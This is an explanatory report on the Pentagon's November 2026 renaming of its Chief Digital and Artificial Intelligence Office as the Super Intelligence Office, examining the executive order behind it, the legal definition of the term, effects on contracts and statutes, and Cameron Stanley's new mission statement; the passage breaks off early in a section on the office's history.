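# The Pentagon's renaming of its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office as the Super Intelligence Office (November 2026)

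## The renaming and the kinds of evidence about it

The Super Intelligence Office (SIO) is the Pentagon's central office for data and artificial intelligence. It was called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) until November 13, 2026, when the US Department of War announced the new name. The department also announced a logo, new social media accounts and a new web address, SI.mil, according to *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the department's press release. The department was following Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on September 29. The order requires federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" as far as the law allows. Cameron Stanley still runs the office.

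### The office and the department around it

"CDAO" stood for both the office and the official who ran it. *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, describes that official as the department's senior official for AI. A February 2022 memo directed the CDAO to write the department's strategy and policy for data, analytics and AI, and to remove internal barriers to their use. The office would also build shared digital infrastructure on which the military services could develop their own tools, spread proven tools, and send digital help quickly in a crisis.

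That job is mostly getting a huge organization to use existing AI, and involves very little invention. In August 2026, the CDAO's website still described Stanley's role as speeding up the department's adoption of data, analytics and AI.

The coverage repeatedly mentions two of the office's programs, the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform. The company Palantir built Maven, which *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes as the Pentagon's flagship AI software for command and control, battlefield awareness and intelligence. The CDAO described the War Data Platform on its website as a layer of standardized data access on which developers across the department could build AI agents and other applications.

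The parent department's legal name is still the Department of Defense, and only Congress can change it. Trump's Executive Order 14347, of September 5, 2025, introduced "Department of War" as a secondary name, with matching secondary titles for officials. Steve Feinberg, the Deputy Secretary of Defense by statute, therefore also uses the title "Deputy Secretary of War."

The House passed a defense policy bill on July 22, 2026 that would make the Department of War name official, as AP reported in *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026). The vote was 216 to 212. According to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put 'Department of War' Name Into Law*, the House version would apply the new titles throughout federal laws and records, while a Senate committee's version would amend specified provisions of the US Code. When that article was published on October 26, the name was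 still based on the executive order, and a month later Vincent still described an act of Congress as a requirement. Both "Department of War" and "Super Intelligence" in the office's full name therefore come from presidential orders on terminology.

### "Super Intelligence" and "superintelligence"

Researchers were using the term "superintelligence", written as one word, before the Pentagon renamed the office. They use it to mean a system that far exceeds the best humans in virtually every field. Vincent writes that academia and industry usually use the term for hypothetical future systems that go beyond human-level general intelligence.

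The September order uses "Super Intelligence" to mean whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The statutory definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. It therefore includes a program that forecasts which truck engines will fail next month, though nobody would call that program a superintelligence.

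"Super intelligence" and "superintelligence" are easy to confuse, especially aloud, and at first it was unclear which one Trump meant. When he announced the new term, Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, pointed out that the word already had a meaning and asked the White House whether he had intended it, but got no immediate reply. The order settled the official usage a week later, whatever Trump had in mind, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as replacing one term with another. So the office's new name is not evidence that the Pentagon has a superintelligence or is close to having one.

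The label might come to cover more or less than AI does now if Congress enacted a new legal definition. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft one.

### Timeline, September to December 2026

- Before September 22: Trump posted several polls on Truth Social, his social network, asking followers for a new name for AI. "Superior intelligence" won at least one of them, according to Walker, who gives no exact dates. Protests over data centers and worries about jobs were in the news at the time.
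- September 22: Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that US documents would now use "super" in place of "artificial", a word that in his view makes the technology "sound fake". He also promised to encourage the technology and not rein it in. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, could find no official transcript that day and warned that news outlets' versions of the remarks differed in places. By that evening Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, was setting the president's label beside the phrase's original meaning for readers of Defense One, a military news site.
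- September 23: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, outlined the administration's approach to the technology in a speech to the UN Security Council.
- September 29: Trump signed the order after a White House summit with technology executives, who signed a separate accord of their own, as Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported.
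- By October 2: The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops the government's voluntary AI standards, had posted a notice that it was updating its communications to include the new term, according to Wiley.
- November 13: The Department of War renamed the CDAO. It said the change would reach its digital systems, applications and component headquarters "over the coming weeks".
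- By November 17: The Treasury, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and State departments had retitled their chief AI officers as chief SI officers. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) relayed this from another trade outlet, GovCIO.
- November 24: Vincent reported that the SIO's redesigned website named only two of the office's leaders, and that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System.
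- November 28: The 60 days for the draft legal definition ran out. In early December it was unclear whether Kratsios had delivered it.

Civilian departments made the same kind of change as the Pentagon within the same few weeks, so the Pentagon most likely adopted the new name simply to comply with the order. This counts against treating the name as a hint about something the military has built.

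The other is how little time has passed. The renaming came 45 days after the order, and by December 5 it was 22 days old. A web page can change in an afternoon, but budgets and chains of command usually take far longer, so the lack of visible change in them is weak evidence for now.

### What changed? A question in five parts

The renaming could easily have changed the website but not the law, so this report splits the question "What changed?" into five parts that someone could check.

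| Part | What to check | Evidence that bears on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal powers | Whether the office gained or lost any authority on November 13 | The September order, statutes, legal analysis |
| Mission | Whether the department gave the office a different job | The memos that set its duties, the announcement, Stanley's statements |
| Organization | Whether its superiors, divisions, leaders or staff are different | Official memos, organization charts, congressional research |
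| Programs | Whether Maven, the War Data Platform and others started, stopped, grew or shrank because of the change | Budgets, contracts, user numbers |
| Public information | Whether outsiders can learn more or less about the office | The website before and after, reporters' questions and the replies |

Legal texts alone can almost settle whether the renaming changed any powers. Wiley reads the order as leaving existing statutes, regulations and contracts unchanged until an agency or Congress amends them. The texts can't show whether officials have begun to use an existing power in a new way.

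The department's statements about the office's mission are good evidence of what it wants people to think the office is for, but much poorer evidence of what the staff do. Secondhand versions of those statements also need care. Military AI opened its article by claiming that, according to the Pentagon, the rebrand "changes the name, not the mission". The promise that both it and Newsroom America go on to report is narrower: existing programs, industry solicitations and partnerships will continue uninterrupted. An office can keep all its programs and still get a new mission. Stanley did describe the mission in new words, so the old and new descriptions need comparing line by line.

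The office has already been reorganized once without being renamed. In August 2025 Feinberg moved the CDAO, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service called this "an effective demotion". The department can evidently change an office's name and structure separately, so evidence of the structure should come from dated memos and charts, not the title. Such records have been hard to come by since the renaming. Pentagon spokespersons gave Vincent no updated account of the office's setup or leadership.

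It is hard to tell from program data whether the renaming had any effect, because military use of Maven and spending on it were already surging in 2026. Vincent attributes much of that growth to a directive from the department's leaders to make the software a program of record, meaning one with its own budget line and formal management. If Maven has more users next spring than in November, the earlier trend will probably be the reason. To credit the renaming, someone would have to find a break in the trend or a decision that officials tied to the new name.

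The easiest difference to see is in public information. Earlier in 2026 the CDAO's website named its chief of staff, the directors of Maven and the War Data Platform, and four deputies, in addition to Stanley and the principal deputy, Andrew Mapes. By late November only Stanley and Mapes were listed. Anyone with saved copies of the two sites can confirm this. The reason for the change is harder to establish. The department was redesigning the site to fit the new name, but an anonymous source also told Vincent that the Maven director had left the post and that several other senior roles were empty. Some of the names may therefore be missing because of turnover, which could have happened under the old name too.

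Expert opinion doesn't fit neatly into any of the five rows. Much of it concerns whether the new name is a good one. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts call the term "more aspirational than accurate", which could be true even if nothing inside the office had changed. Other experts have commented on consequences, especially what the office has stopped telling the public. Savan Kong, formerly the department's first chief experience officer, told Vincent that reorganizing is normal but that the identity of Maven's director "isn't a minor detail". His comment helps in judging how much the missing names matter, but it can't establish why they are missing.

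## The presidential order and the law

The September order changed what federal agencies call a technology but not the law on it, as the lawyers who reviewed the order in its first days agreed. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, called the immediate change "linguistic". The harder legal problems arise because Congress has written the Pentagon office's old name into statutes and the White House wants a new legal definition to go with the new term.

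### From a speech to an order in one week

Trump's proposal at the UN on September 22 was about the wording of US documents, and Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) described it that way the next day. Trump then held another poll on Truth Social. Stanciuc reports that "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" this time, with 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and that the order cites no other consultation.

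On September 23 Kratsios told a UN Security Council meeting on artificial intelligence and international security that governments should avoid creating new international bodies that could hold back innovation. Kratsios also pointed to American work on testing models, coordinating cybersecurity and giving law enforcement tools against harmful uses. Six days later the order assigned Kratsios to draft a legal definition, so Wiley expects the speech to be the foundation for the draft. The speech may indicate the proposal's tone, but opposition to international regulators doesn't settle which systems, such as spam filters, would count as Super Intelligence.

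Trump signed the order on September 29, hours after nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders came to lunch at the White House to discuss the risks of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). The order itself is about terminology. He also signed a voluntary accord with industry that day, which Edwards (2026), in *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' EO, Industry Accord*, describes as covering safety controls for frontier models, the most capable ones.

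The order and the accord are easy to confuse because Trump posted two pages on Truth Social under the order's title, and the second had six executives' signatures next to his own. Stanciuc lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. An executive order needs only the president's signature, and Compton reported the accord as a separate document, so the six almost certainly signed the accord. Their signatures are weak evidence that they like the new word and no evidence that they had a view on renaming a Pentagon office.

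### What the order requires

The order opens with its reasons, which are that today's frontier systems far exceed what people envisioned when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use, and that they "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The claim about what people envisioned is doubtful. The term comes from John McCarthy's 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College, in which he and his colleagues conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence.

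The accuracy of the order's reasons matters little legally, because they explain the order and don't command anything. But the reasons are about frontier systems, while the definition further down covers every system that the law already calls AI, however simple. Someone who read only the opening would therefore get a much narrower idea of "Super Intelligence" than the one agencies have to use.

The order requires executive departments and agencies to use the new term and its abbreviation, "SI", in letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy papers and any other official document that isn't a statute. Congress, the courts, the states, companies and private citizens can still say "AI", although Giella reports that Trump has called people who do so "the enemy".

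Agencies must make the switch "to the maximum extent permitted by law", a phrase common in presidential orders because an order can't override a statute. Stanciuc takes it as a sign that the order may not reach very far. The order can't change the wording of statutes, but it can change the wording of thousands of agency web pages and press releases, which is where most people will see the term.

The order also applies only going forward. According to Wiley, it does not alter existing regulations, contracts, grants or earlier presidential actions, including Trump's own orders. Executive Order 14409, which he signed less than four months earlier, can keep its Federal Register title, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Anyone searching federal documents for the government's policy on this technology will therefore need to use both terms for years.

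### The borrowed definition

The order uses the statutory definition of AI in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code and adds no description of its own. The definition requires a system to make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments".

The provision, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, also describes such systems as using inputs from machines and people to perceive an environment, turning those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and using the models to formulate options. An ordinary spam filter fits this description. People chose its objective, and it takes in incoming mail, which is a virtual environment. It then uses a statistical model, built automatically from messages that people marked as junk, to decide where each new message goes.

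The definition sets no minimum level of ability. A spam filter and the strongest model at a frontier lab both meet it, and both have counted as "Super Intelligence" in federal documents since September 29. The definition also requires objectives that humans have defined, so a lawyer could argue that it excludes a machine pursuing goals entirely of its own, which is the kind of superintelligence many researchers worry about.

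The definition also applies more narrowly than the coverage suggests. The official text on GovInfo, the government's publishing site, introduces it with the words "In this chapter", so on its own it governs only the chapter of the code on the national AI initiative and related research. Other laws and orders can adopt it by reference, as the September order does, but it does not replace the definition in a statute that has its own.

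### Five pieces of text

The table applies these rules to five documents that the Pentagon or another agency might have on file.

| Text | Does the wording change? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A web page written in December 2026 | Yes, to "Super Intelligence" or "SI" | Websites are on the order's list, and the page is new |
| The job title "chief AI officer" | Yes, if the agency can set the title itself | The title appears in letters, reports and web pages that the order covers |
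| A 2025 contract for "artificial intelligence services" | No, unless someone amends the contract | The order leaves existing contracts alone |
| A regulation issued in 2024 | No, until the agency amends it | The order leaves existing regulations alone |
| Section 9401(3) of title 15 | No, until Congress amends it | A president can't rewrite a statute |

Some of these answers become more complicated over time. If the Pentagon extends the 2025 contract in 2027, the original clauses will still use "AI", the new cover letter will use "SI", and a clause added in the extension could use either term. Wiley expects the new term to appear in solicitations and other procurement documents, so files that mix the two will probably be common.

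New regulations are a harder case. The order favors "SI" in them because they aren't statutes, but agencies write regulations to carry out statutes. If a statute says "artificial intelligence" and the regulation uses only the new term, that could lead to a dispute over whether the two mean the same thing. The cautious solution is to use the new term and define it by reference to the old one, as the order itself does.

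Names set by Congress should also stay the same. The chapter that defines AI refers to a National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which Congress established by statute. An agency could describe the committee as advising on SI, but only Congress can change its legal name.

### An office that Congress knows by its old name

The Pentagon's leaders set up the office by internal memo, so they could rename it without asking Congress. But Congress has since written the title of the office's head, Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, into several laws.

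The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, for example, refers to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer by title. Section 1521 confirms the officer's authority to access and control data from across the department on the secretary's behalf, and provides for a governing council with the officer's title in its name. Section 1542 directs the officer to develop a "bug bounty" program, which pays outsiders to find flaws, for the large AI models that the department is bringing into its operations. Section 238 of the act for fiscal year 2019 requires the secretary to designate a senior official to coordinate the department's work on AI, but doesn't use the title.

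These duties continue under the new name. A law that assigns a duty to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer assigns it to whoever holds that post, and the sensible reading is that the head of the SIO still holds it. When Congress renames an office, it often adds a sentence saying that references to the old name in other laws mean the new one. No such sentence exists here, so careful lawyers in the department will probably keep using the old title in documents that must match the statute, such as reports to Congress and delegations of authority.

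Under section 125 of title 10, the secretary has wide freedom to reorganize the department, but generally can't substantially transfer or abolish a function that a law has assigned to a particular official. The department can therefore retitle its chief digital and artificial intelligence officer on its own, but it may need an act of Congress to give that officer's statutory duties to another part of the Pentagon. The September order doesn't change that limit.

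The September order goes further than the one that made "Department of War" a secondary name for the department, because it directs agencies to replace a term rather than add a second one. The legal result for the office is still much the same, since it has a new name for public use but the old one remains in statute.

The department changed more of the name than the order required. Swapping the terms alone would have produced the "Chief Digital and Super Intelligence Office", but the department also dropped "Chief Digital and". It may have just wanted a shorter name and a simple web address like SI.mil. But the office's duties include data and analytics as well as AI, so the removal of "digital" is the one part of the renaming that might reflect a decision about the office itself. Only the department's own statements or memos could show whether it does.

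### The 60-day proposal

Kratsios had 60 days to consult other agencies as appropriate and submit draft legislation defining Super Intelligence, along with possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. He was also to recommend any further steps the president should take to spread the definition through the executive branch.

Kratsios's draft could keep the present definition and change only the label, which would bring the statutes into line with the order and alter almost nothing else. Or it could reserve "Super Intelligence" for the most capable systems, which would fit the order's stated reasons far better. The law would then still need a word for everything else, presumably "artificial intelligence", and the SIO's name would cover only part of its work. The draft could also broaden the definition, which could extend AI laws to software that none of them now covers.

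Wiley thinks Congress would have to adjust the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act (the source of the current definition), the CHIPS and Science Act, and the laws authorizing AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. These mostly concern civilian research. To put the SIO's new name in law, the administration would also have to ask Congress to change the defense acts that name the CDAO.

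It is still unclear whether Kratsios met the November 28 deadline, which fell on the Saturday after Thanksgiving, so a delay of a few days would not be significant. The order required a submission, and officials can circulate a draft within the White House for months before anyone outside sees it. On December 6, Giella was still giving the borrowed definition as the federal meaning of the term.

Even a finished draft would have no legal force until Congress passed it, and some members have already objected. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed in early December that from next year Congress wouldn't call AI "SI" except when it meant a frontier language model at or near real superintelligence, according to Giella. Lieu alone can't control what Congress does, but his statement shows the kind of opposition the administration faces. He would accept the term only in a sense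 close to the one researchers use, which is far narrower than the order's.

Other lawmakers use nearly the same word for something they want to ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy "Artificial Superintelligence". The definition covers AI systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

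If that bill passed while the September order stood, the government would have a Super Intelligence Office while building superintelligence was a crime punishable by prison. The two would not strictly contradict each other, because the terms have separate definitions and the SIO's everyday software would fall far outside the banned category. But judges, contractors and journalists would have to check which definition applied each time. The bill is only a proposal, but any law that used "superintelligence" in something like its research sense would create the same problem.

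### Two vocabularies in contracts and compliance

Companies that deal with the government already face a practical issue, which Dickey sees as how to manage two terms that cover the same systems in some settings but perhaps not in all. Statutes, state laws, contracts, company policies and the questionnaires that buyers send to suppliers may keep the old term while federal agencies use the new one. Wiley adds international standards and corporate governance rules.

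States do not have to adopt the federal term. In an order dated September 30, the day after Trump's, Governor Gavin Newsom of California told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. A company that sells the same software to both governments may now have to describe it differently to each. Giella reports that the administration's Super Intelligence Task Force recently issued guidance on AI compliance, so companies also encounter the federal term in their compliance work.

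The most likely harm is probably a simple mistake. For example, a small firm that supplies the Pentagon with a document search tool might have disclosed that the tool uses "artificial intelligence", as its 2025 contract requires. In 2027 it has to state on a form whether the product contains "Super Intelligence". An employee who knows the term from news about hypothetical machines smarter than any human ticks "no". Under the order's definition the right answer is almost certainly "yes", so the firm has made a false statement to the government.

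A contract can prevent this by stating that "SI" and "AI" both have the meaning in section 9401(3). But if Congress changes that definition, the contract could cover more or fewer products partway through its term. Parties who want to avoid that would have to write out the definition in full or tie it to the version in force on the day they signed.

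## The department's announcement and Cameron Stanley's mission statement

Neither the September order nor the department's November 13 press release explains why the Pentagon dropped "Chief Digital and" from the office's name. Most of the release is about a logo, a web address and two social media accounts. It also includes a new mission statement from Cameron Stanley, the head of the office, which is the part that could point to a real change.

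### What the department announced

The full text of the announcement is in Soldier Systems' *Near Earth Autonomy Demonstrates Hazard Avoidance and Adaptive Mission Execution* (2026), a page of military trade news that opens with an unrelated helicopter test. The site posted the release on November 18 and kept the words "announced today", but Newsroom America had carried the same announcement on November 13, so the earlier date is correct.

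The department listed a new name, logo, website and social media accounts under the heading "What's New". The name took effect immediately. The office's public information moved to SI.mil, along with the pages where companies look for contracts and partnerships. The new accounts are "DoW SIO" on LinkedIn and @SIODoW on X. The department did not say when it would finish extending the new name to its internal systems and component headquarters.

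Nothing on the list concerns a budget, a chain of command or a duty. This is some evidence that the office gained no new authority that day, but the Pentagon normally makes such changes by memo and might have left them out of a press release.

The department also described the president's instructions too broadly. It wrote that Trump had directed a change in both federal terminology and "national security strategy", from "legacy artificial intelligence" to Super Intelligence, but the order covers only the terminology. "Legacy" usually describes an old system that an organization still uses while replacing it, so a reader could easily think that Super Intelligence is a successor to AI and not just a new term for it.

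The release names Stanley without a job title, although other departments were giving their chief AI officers new titles. Military AI described Stanley as "the Pentagon's top AI official".

### Who said the mission was unchanged

Military AI reported in a subheading that the mission was unchanged, attributing this to the Pentagon without quotation marks or a named official. The department did not write this in its release. It came closest when it wrote that existing "operational programs, industry solicitations and defense partnerships will continue uninterrupted" under the new name. Military AI's staff writer probably inferred the rest.

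That promise is in the department's own words, outside its quotations from Stanley. Vincent credits it to "Stanley's announcement", which is reasonable since Stanley runs the office, but the release doesn't show that he said it himself.

The promise is also fairly narrow. It offers some reassurance to a company halfway through bidding for a contract, but not to an employee wondering about a reorganization, because the department made no commitment about staff, leaders, the size of programs or what the office will take on next.

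The Pentagon gave a similar assurance during the August 2025 reorganization, when a defense official told DefenseScoop that the CDAO would keep carrying out its statutory responsibilities without interruption. It may well have done so, but it still lost its direct line to the deputy secretary. A promise of continuity therefore doesn't rule out an important reorganization. The 2025 assurance at least covered the office's legal duties, which the department left out of the 2026 one.

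### Stanley and his post

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced Stanley's appointment on January 12, 2026, in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas. MeriTalk, a government technology trade outlet, noted that Stanley had graduated from the Air Force Academy and already knew the Pentagon well.

Stanley's official biography on CDAO's old website covers the rest of his career. In 2021 and 2022 he ran Project Maven, the effort that later produced the Maven Smart System. From 2022 to 2024 he was chief data officer for the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security, and he then led national security work at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Earlier he had been a science adviser at US Southern Command and had held posts in the organization that countered roadside bombs. Most of these jobs involved getting new technology to troops quickly. That experience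 suits an office that spreads existing AI through the military, but it would be an unusual background for someone hired to invent a superintelligence.

Stanley reports to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the department's chief technology officer. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem* places the office under Michael, in a group that includes the research agency DARPA. A new duty for the office would normally have to come from Michael, Feinberg, Hegseth or Congress, rather than from Stanley's description of its mission.

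Hegseth's January speech assigned new duties with deadlines, but Stanley's November statement does not. Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Stanley's team had 30 days to define measures of how fast the department was putting AI into use on its priority projects, and then had to report at least monthly. The military services had 30 days to give the office catalogs of their data.

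### "Beyond experimental prototypes"

Stanley first called the new name a "clear signal" of the department's direction. He then said that "we have moved beyond experimental prototypes."

That was true of Maven long before November. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee on May 14 that the software had more than 50,000 users and that US forces were relying on it in Operation Epic Fury, the war with Iran. AFCEA's *Promoting Faith in AI for National Security*, which predates the renaming, reports that Stanley's deputy, Andrew Mapes, also described the office as moving beyond its early pilots and limited experiments.

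The office was still experimenting this year, so Stanley can't have meant that it had stopped. The January strategy was meant to "unleash experimentation", according to the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. In May, Stanley told Congress that programs of record are built for scale but not for speed, so the office had launched seven quick projects modeled on the early Project Maven. He described one of them, Swarm Forge, as a drone-swarm program still in testing. The CDAO made a bolder claim on its website, that Swarm Forge had taken new drone capabilities from development to trained operators in 90 days, but even by that account the office was developing something new this year.

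Stanley also said in May that the office had cut the time needed to award "other transaction" agreements from years to as little as 45 days. The department commonly uses these flexible agreements to pay for prototypes, so the faster awards are another sign that it has not finished with prototypes.

The sentence most likely means that AI has become ordinary military equipment, at least in some commands. Because the next sentence is about "Super Intelligence", a reader could also conclude that the Pentagon has a superintelligence past the prototype stage. But Stanley's testimony is about targeting software, chatbots and shared databases.

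### "Sovereign Super Intelligence"

Stanley then said the office's mission is "to harness the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence". The September order defines "Super Intelligence", but the department did not define "sovereign" in the release. No later explanation from Stanley had turned up in news coverage by early December.

Elsewhere, "sovereign AI" usually means that a country can build or run AI without depending on another. Nvidia, which sells governments the chips for this, uses the term for a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. In Europe, much of the concern is dependence on American companies. Cloud providers use "sovereign" more loosely. Amazon Web Services, Stanley's former employer, offers a "European Sovereign Cloud" that keeps data and operations inside the European Union, although the parent company is American.

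The Pentagon could mean at least four things by "sovereign Super Intelligence," and a system could fit some of those meanings but not others. Suppose the office runs an American company's language model on government computers at a base in Texas, under a license that forbids certain uses. The model is American and runs on American soil. The government controls the computers but doesn't own the model, and the supplier still limits what the military can do with it. Whether this counts as sovereign depends on which meaning Stanley had in mind.

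The plainest meaning of "sovereign" AI is American-owned, but if that is the meaning, the word adds almost nothing, because the Pentagon already had such AI in the spring. In May the department had agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. All eight, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, are American.

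There is good evidence for the meaning **"controlled by the government"** when it comes to hardware. The department's 2027 budget request included the "AI Arsenal", a plan for secure data centers and supercomputers. A Pentagon official called it "government-owned AI infrastructure" in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The evidence for government ownership of the models is weaker. Stanley told Congress that the department should use commercial innovation, not compete with it. He also said that the largest planned centers would let the department train large, general-purpose "foundation models" on classified data, but he didn't say who would own those models.

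**Run on domestic infrastructure.** In May, Stanley called these large data centers the "brains" of "our sovereign infrastructure". Each would draw at least 100 megawatts and stand on federal land, next to power plants that the military services plan to build on their bases. As a reason for wanting them, he cited Iranian drone and missile attacks on commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war.

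But the plan also includes smaller regional centers of 10 megawatts or more for the military's commands and theaters of operation, and portable units of up to one megawatt that troops could take into the field by truck or ship. A portable unit in a war zone abroad would not be domestic, though the US military would still control it. So if Stanley was thinking of the AI Arsenal, he probably cared more about control than location.

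**Free of suppliers' restrictions.** Hegseth said in January that the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", as Lopez reported. The issue soon arose in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to *AI AND THE DOD*, a post in the personal newsletter garymarklevin, Anthropic objected to contract terms that it feared would allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labeling the company a supply-chain risk. By July the Air Force was warning major contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by September 1, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

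After a fight like that, an official might naturally want AI that no company can restrict. Running it in a government data center wouldn't be enough, because the supplier could still write limits into the license or train the model to refuse some tasks. But this interpretation is based on timing, and neither Hegseth's remark nor the reported warning to contractors used the word "sovereign".

The best guess is that "sovereign" means government control of the computers, mainly because Stanley and the budget had both used the word that way before the renaming. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a law firm's summary, lists $46 billion over several years for a "sovereign AI arsenal". DefenseScoop's report on the supercomputers put the 2027 spending plan at $29.5 billion, and Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request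 to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* described a single $4.2 billion procurement line, with no agency or command named to run it. The three figures cover different parts of the request and may overlap, so adding them could count some money twice. All three were requests, which Congress could change.

If the guess is right, the office's new mission includes a plan that the department had already sent to Congress in the spring, and Stanley only changed the wording in November, from "sovereign infrastructure" to "Sovereign Super Intelligence." The earlier term refers to buildings and machines that someone could inspect, but the new one could mean the same machines, the models on them, or a future system that nobody has built.

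### "Decisive military superiority across every domain"

Stanley said the purpose is to "ensure decisive military superiority across every domain". The US military usually counts five domains: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. "Superiority" has a technical meaning in some of these domains. Air superiority, for example, is enough control of the air at a given time and place that the enemy can't seriously interfere with operations, which is less than total control. Stanley may have been using the word more loosely. He didn't name an opponent, set a date or explain how superiority would be measured.

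The ambition predates the renaming. In August 2025 a defense official promised "AI superiority from laboratory to battlefield", as MeriTalk reported, and the department put "American Military AI Dominance" in the headline of its January press release on the AI strategy. The CDAO wrote on its old website that it wanted to help troops "dominate the future battlespace".

"Ensure" is too strong a word for an office of this kind. The SIO can give a naval commander better information, but superiority at sea also depends on how many ships and missiles the Navy has, and Stanley doesn't buy those. The old aim, "decision advantage", was closer to what software can do. It roughly means understanding a situation and acting on it faster or better than the opponent. Faster targeting isn't necessarily better targeting, but people can at least measure the speed. Stanley told Congress that AI had cut the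 time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East command's area from weeks to hours.

### The old mission statement and the new one

In July 2026 the CDAO still had its previous mission statement on AI.mil. The table compares it with the release, which quotes Stanley and includes a standard paragraph about the office.

| | AI.mil, July 2026 | Release, November 13 | Evidence of a changed duty? |
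| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the office works with | Data, analytics and AI | SI | No. The laws on data still apply, and the office still supports the War Data Platform |
| What it does | Speeds up adoption | "Harnesses" SI and puts tools in warfighters' hands | No. Both describe getting technology into use |
| Whom it serves | Everyone "from the boardroom to the battlefield" | Warfighters | Unclear. The release leaves out business users |
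| What it is for | "Decision advantage" | "Decisive military superiority" | No. The aim is bigger but comes with no new task |
| Slogan | An "AI-first" warfighting force | An "SI-First" military | No. The order required the new term |

"SI-First" is the simplest of these changes because it renames the "AI-first" approach that Pentagon officials had been calling for since at least August 2025. The CDAO had tied "AI-first" to a method, the quick projects that Stanley described to Congress, but the department didn't mention those projects in the release.

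Some of the missing words may mean little, because the old statement filled a web page and the release is short. In a passage on trust, for example, the CDAO promised secure and responsible systems and called people "the ultimate decision-makers". The press office could have cut that passage for space, so its absence doesn't show that the department has dropped human control.

Lack of space explains the loss of "data" and "analytics" less well, because the CDAO had fit both into a one-sentence description of Stanley's job. Their absence matches the removal of "Digital" from the office's name, so someone may have decided to present it purely as an AI office. That would still be a decision about presentation, since Hegseth had given the office more data work only ten months earlier, with the order to collect the services' catalogs.

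The loss of the "boardroom" is more interesting. The old mission had two halves, "advancing deterrence" and "beating bureaucracy", and nothing in the release corresponds to the second, which was about better digital tools for the department's business functions. The department named two programs, Maven and the War Data Platform, which Stanley had presented to Congress as the office's flagships in the war. It left out GenAI.mil, which serves clerks as well as soldiers, and Advana, the older data system that supports the department's accounting and audits.

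This emphasis on combat also began before the renaming. In May, Stanley described separating the War Data Platform from Advana as a way to keep business work apart from the needs of the front line. To remove the business half of the office's mission, the department would have to close or transfer GenAI.mil and the office's other business programs. Closing them is unlikely for now because the department has promised that existing programs will continue.

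## The office's history in official records

The office was less than five years old when the Pentagon renamed it in November 2026, and it had already gone through a merger of four organizations and a move down the chain of command. Dated memos, audits and budget papers record both events, which makes the changes a useful comparison for the renaming.

### The four predecessors

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was the AI part of the merger. The department created it in June 2018, under the chief information officer, to coordinate AI projects costing more than $15 million a year. Its early work included predicting when equipment would need maintenance and helping with disaster relief, according to the Congressional Research Service.

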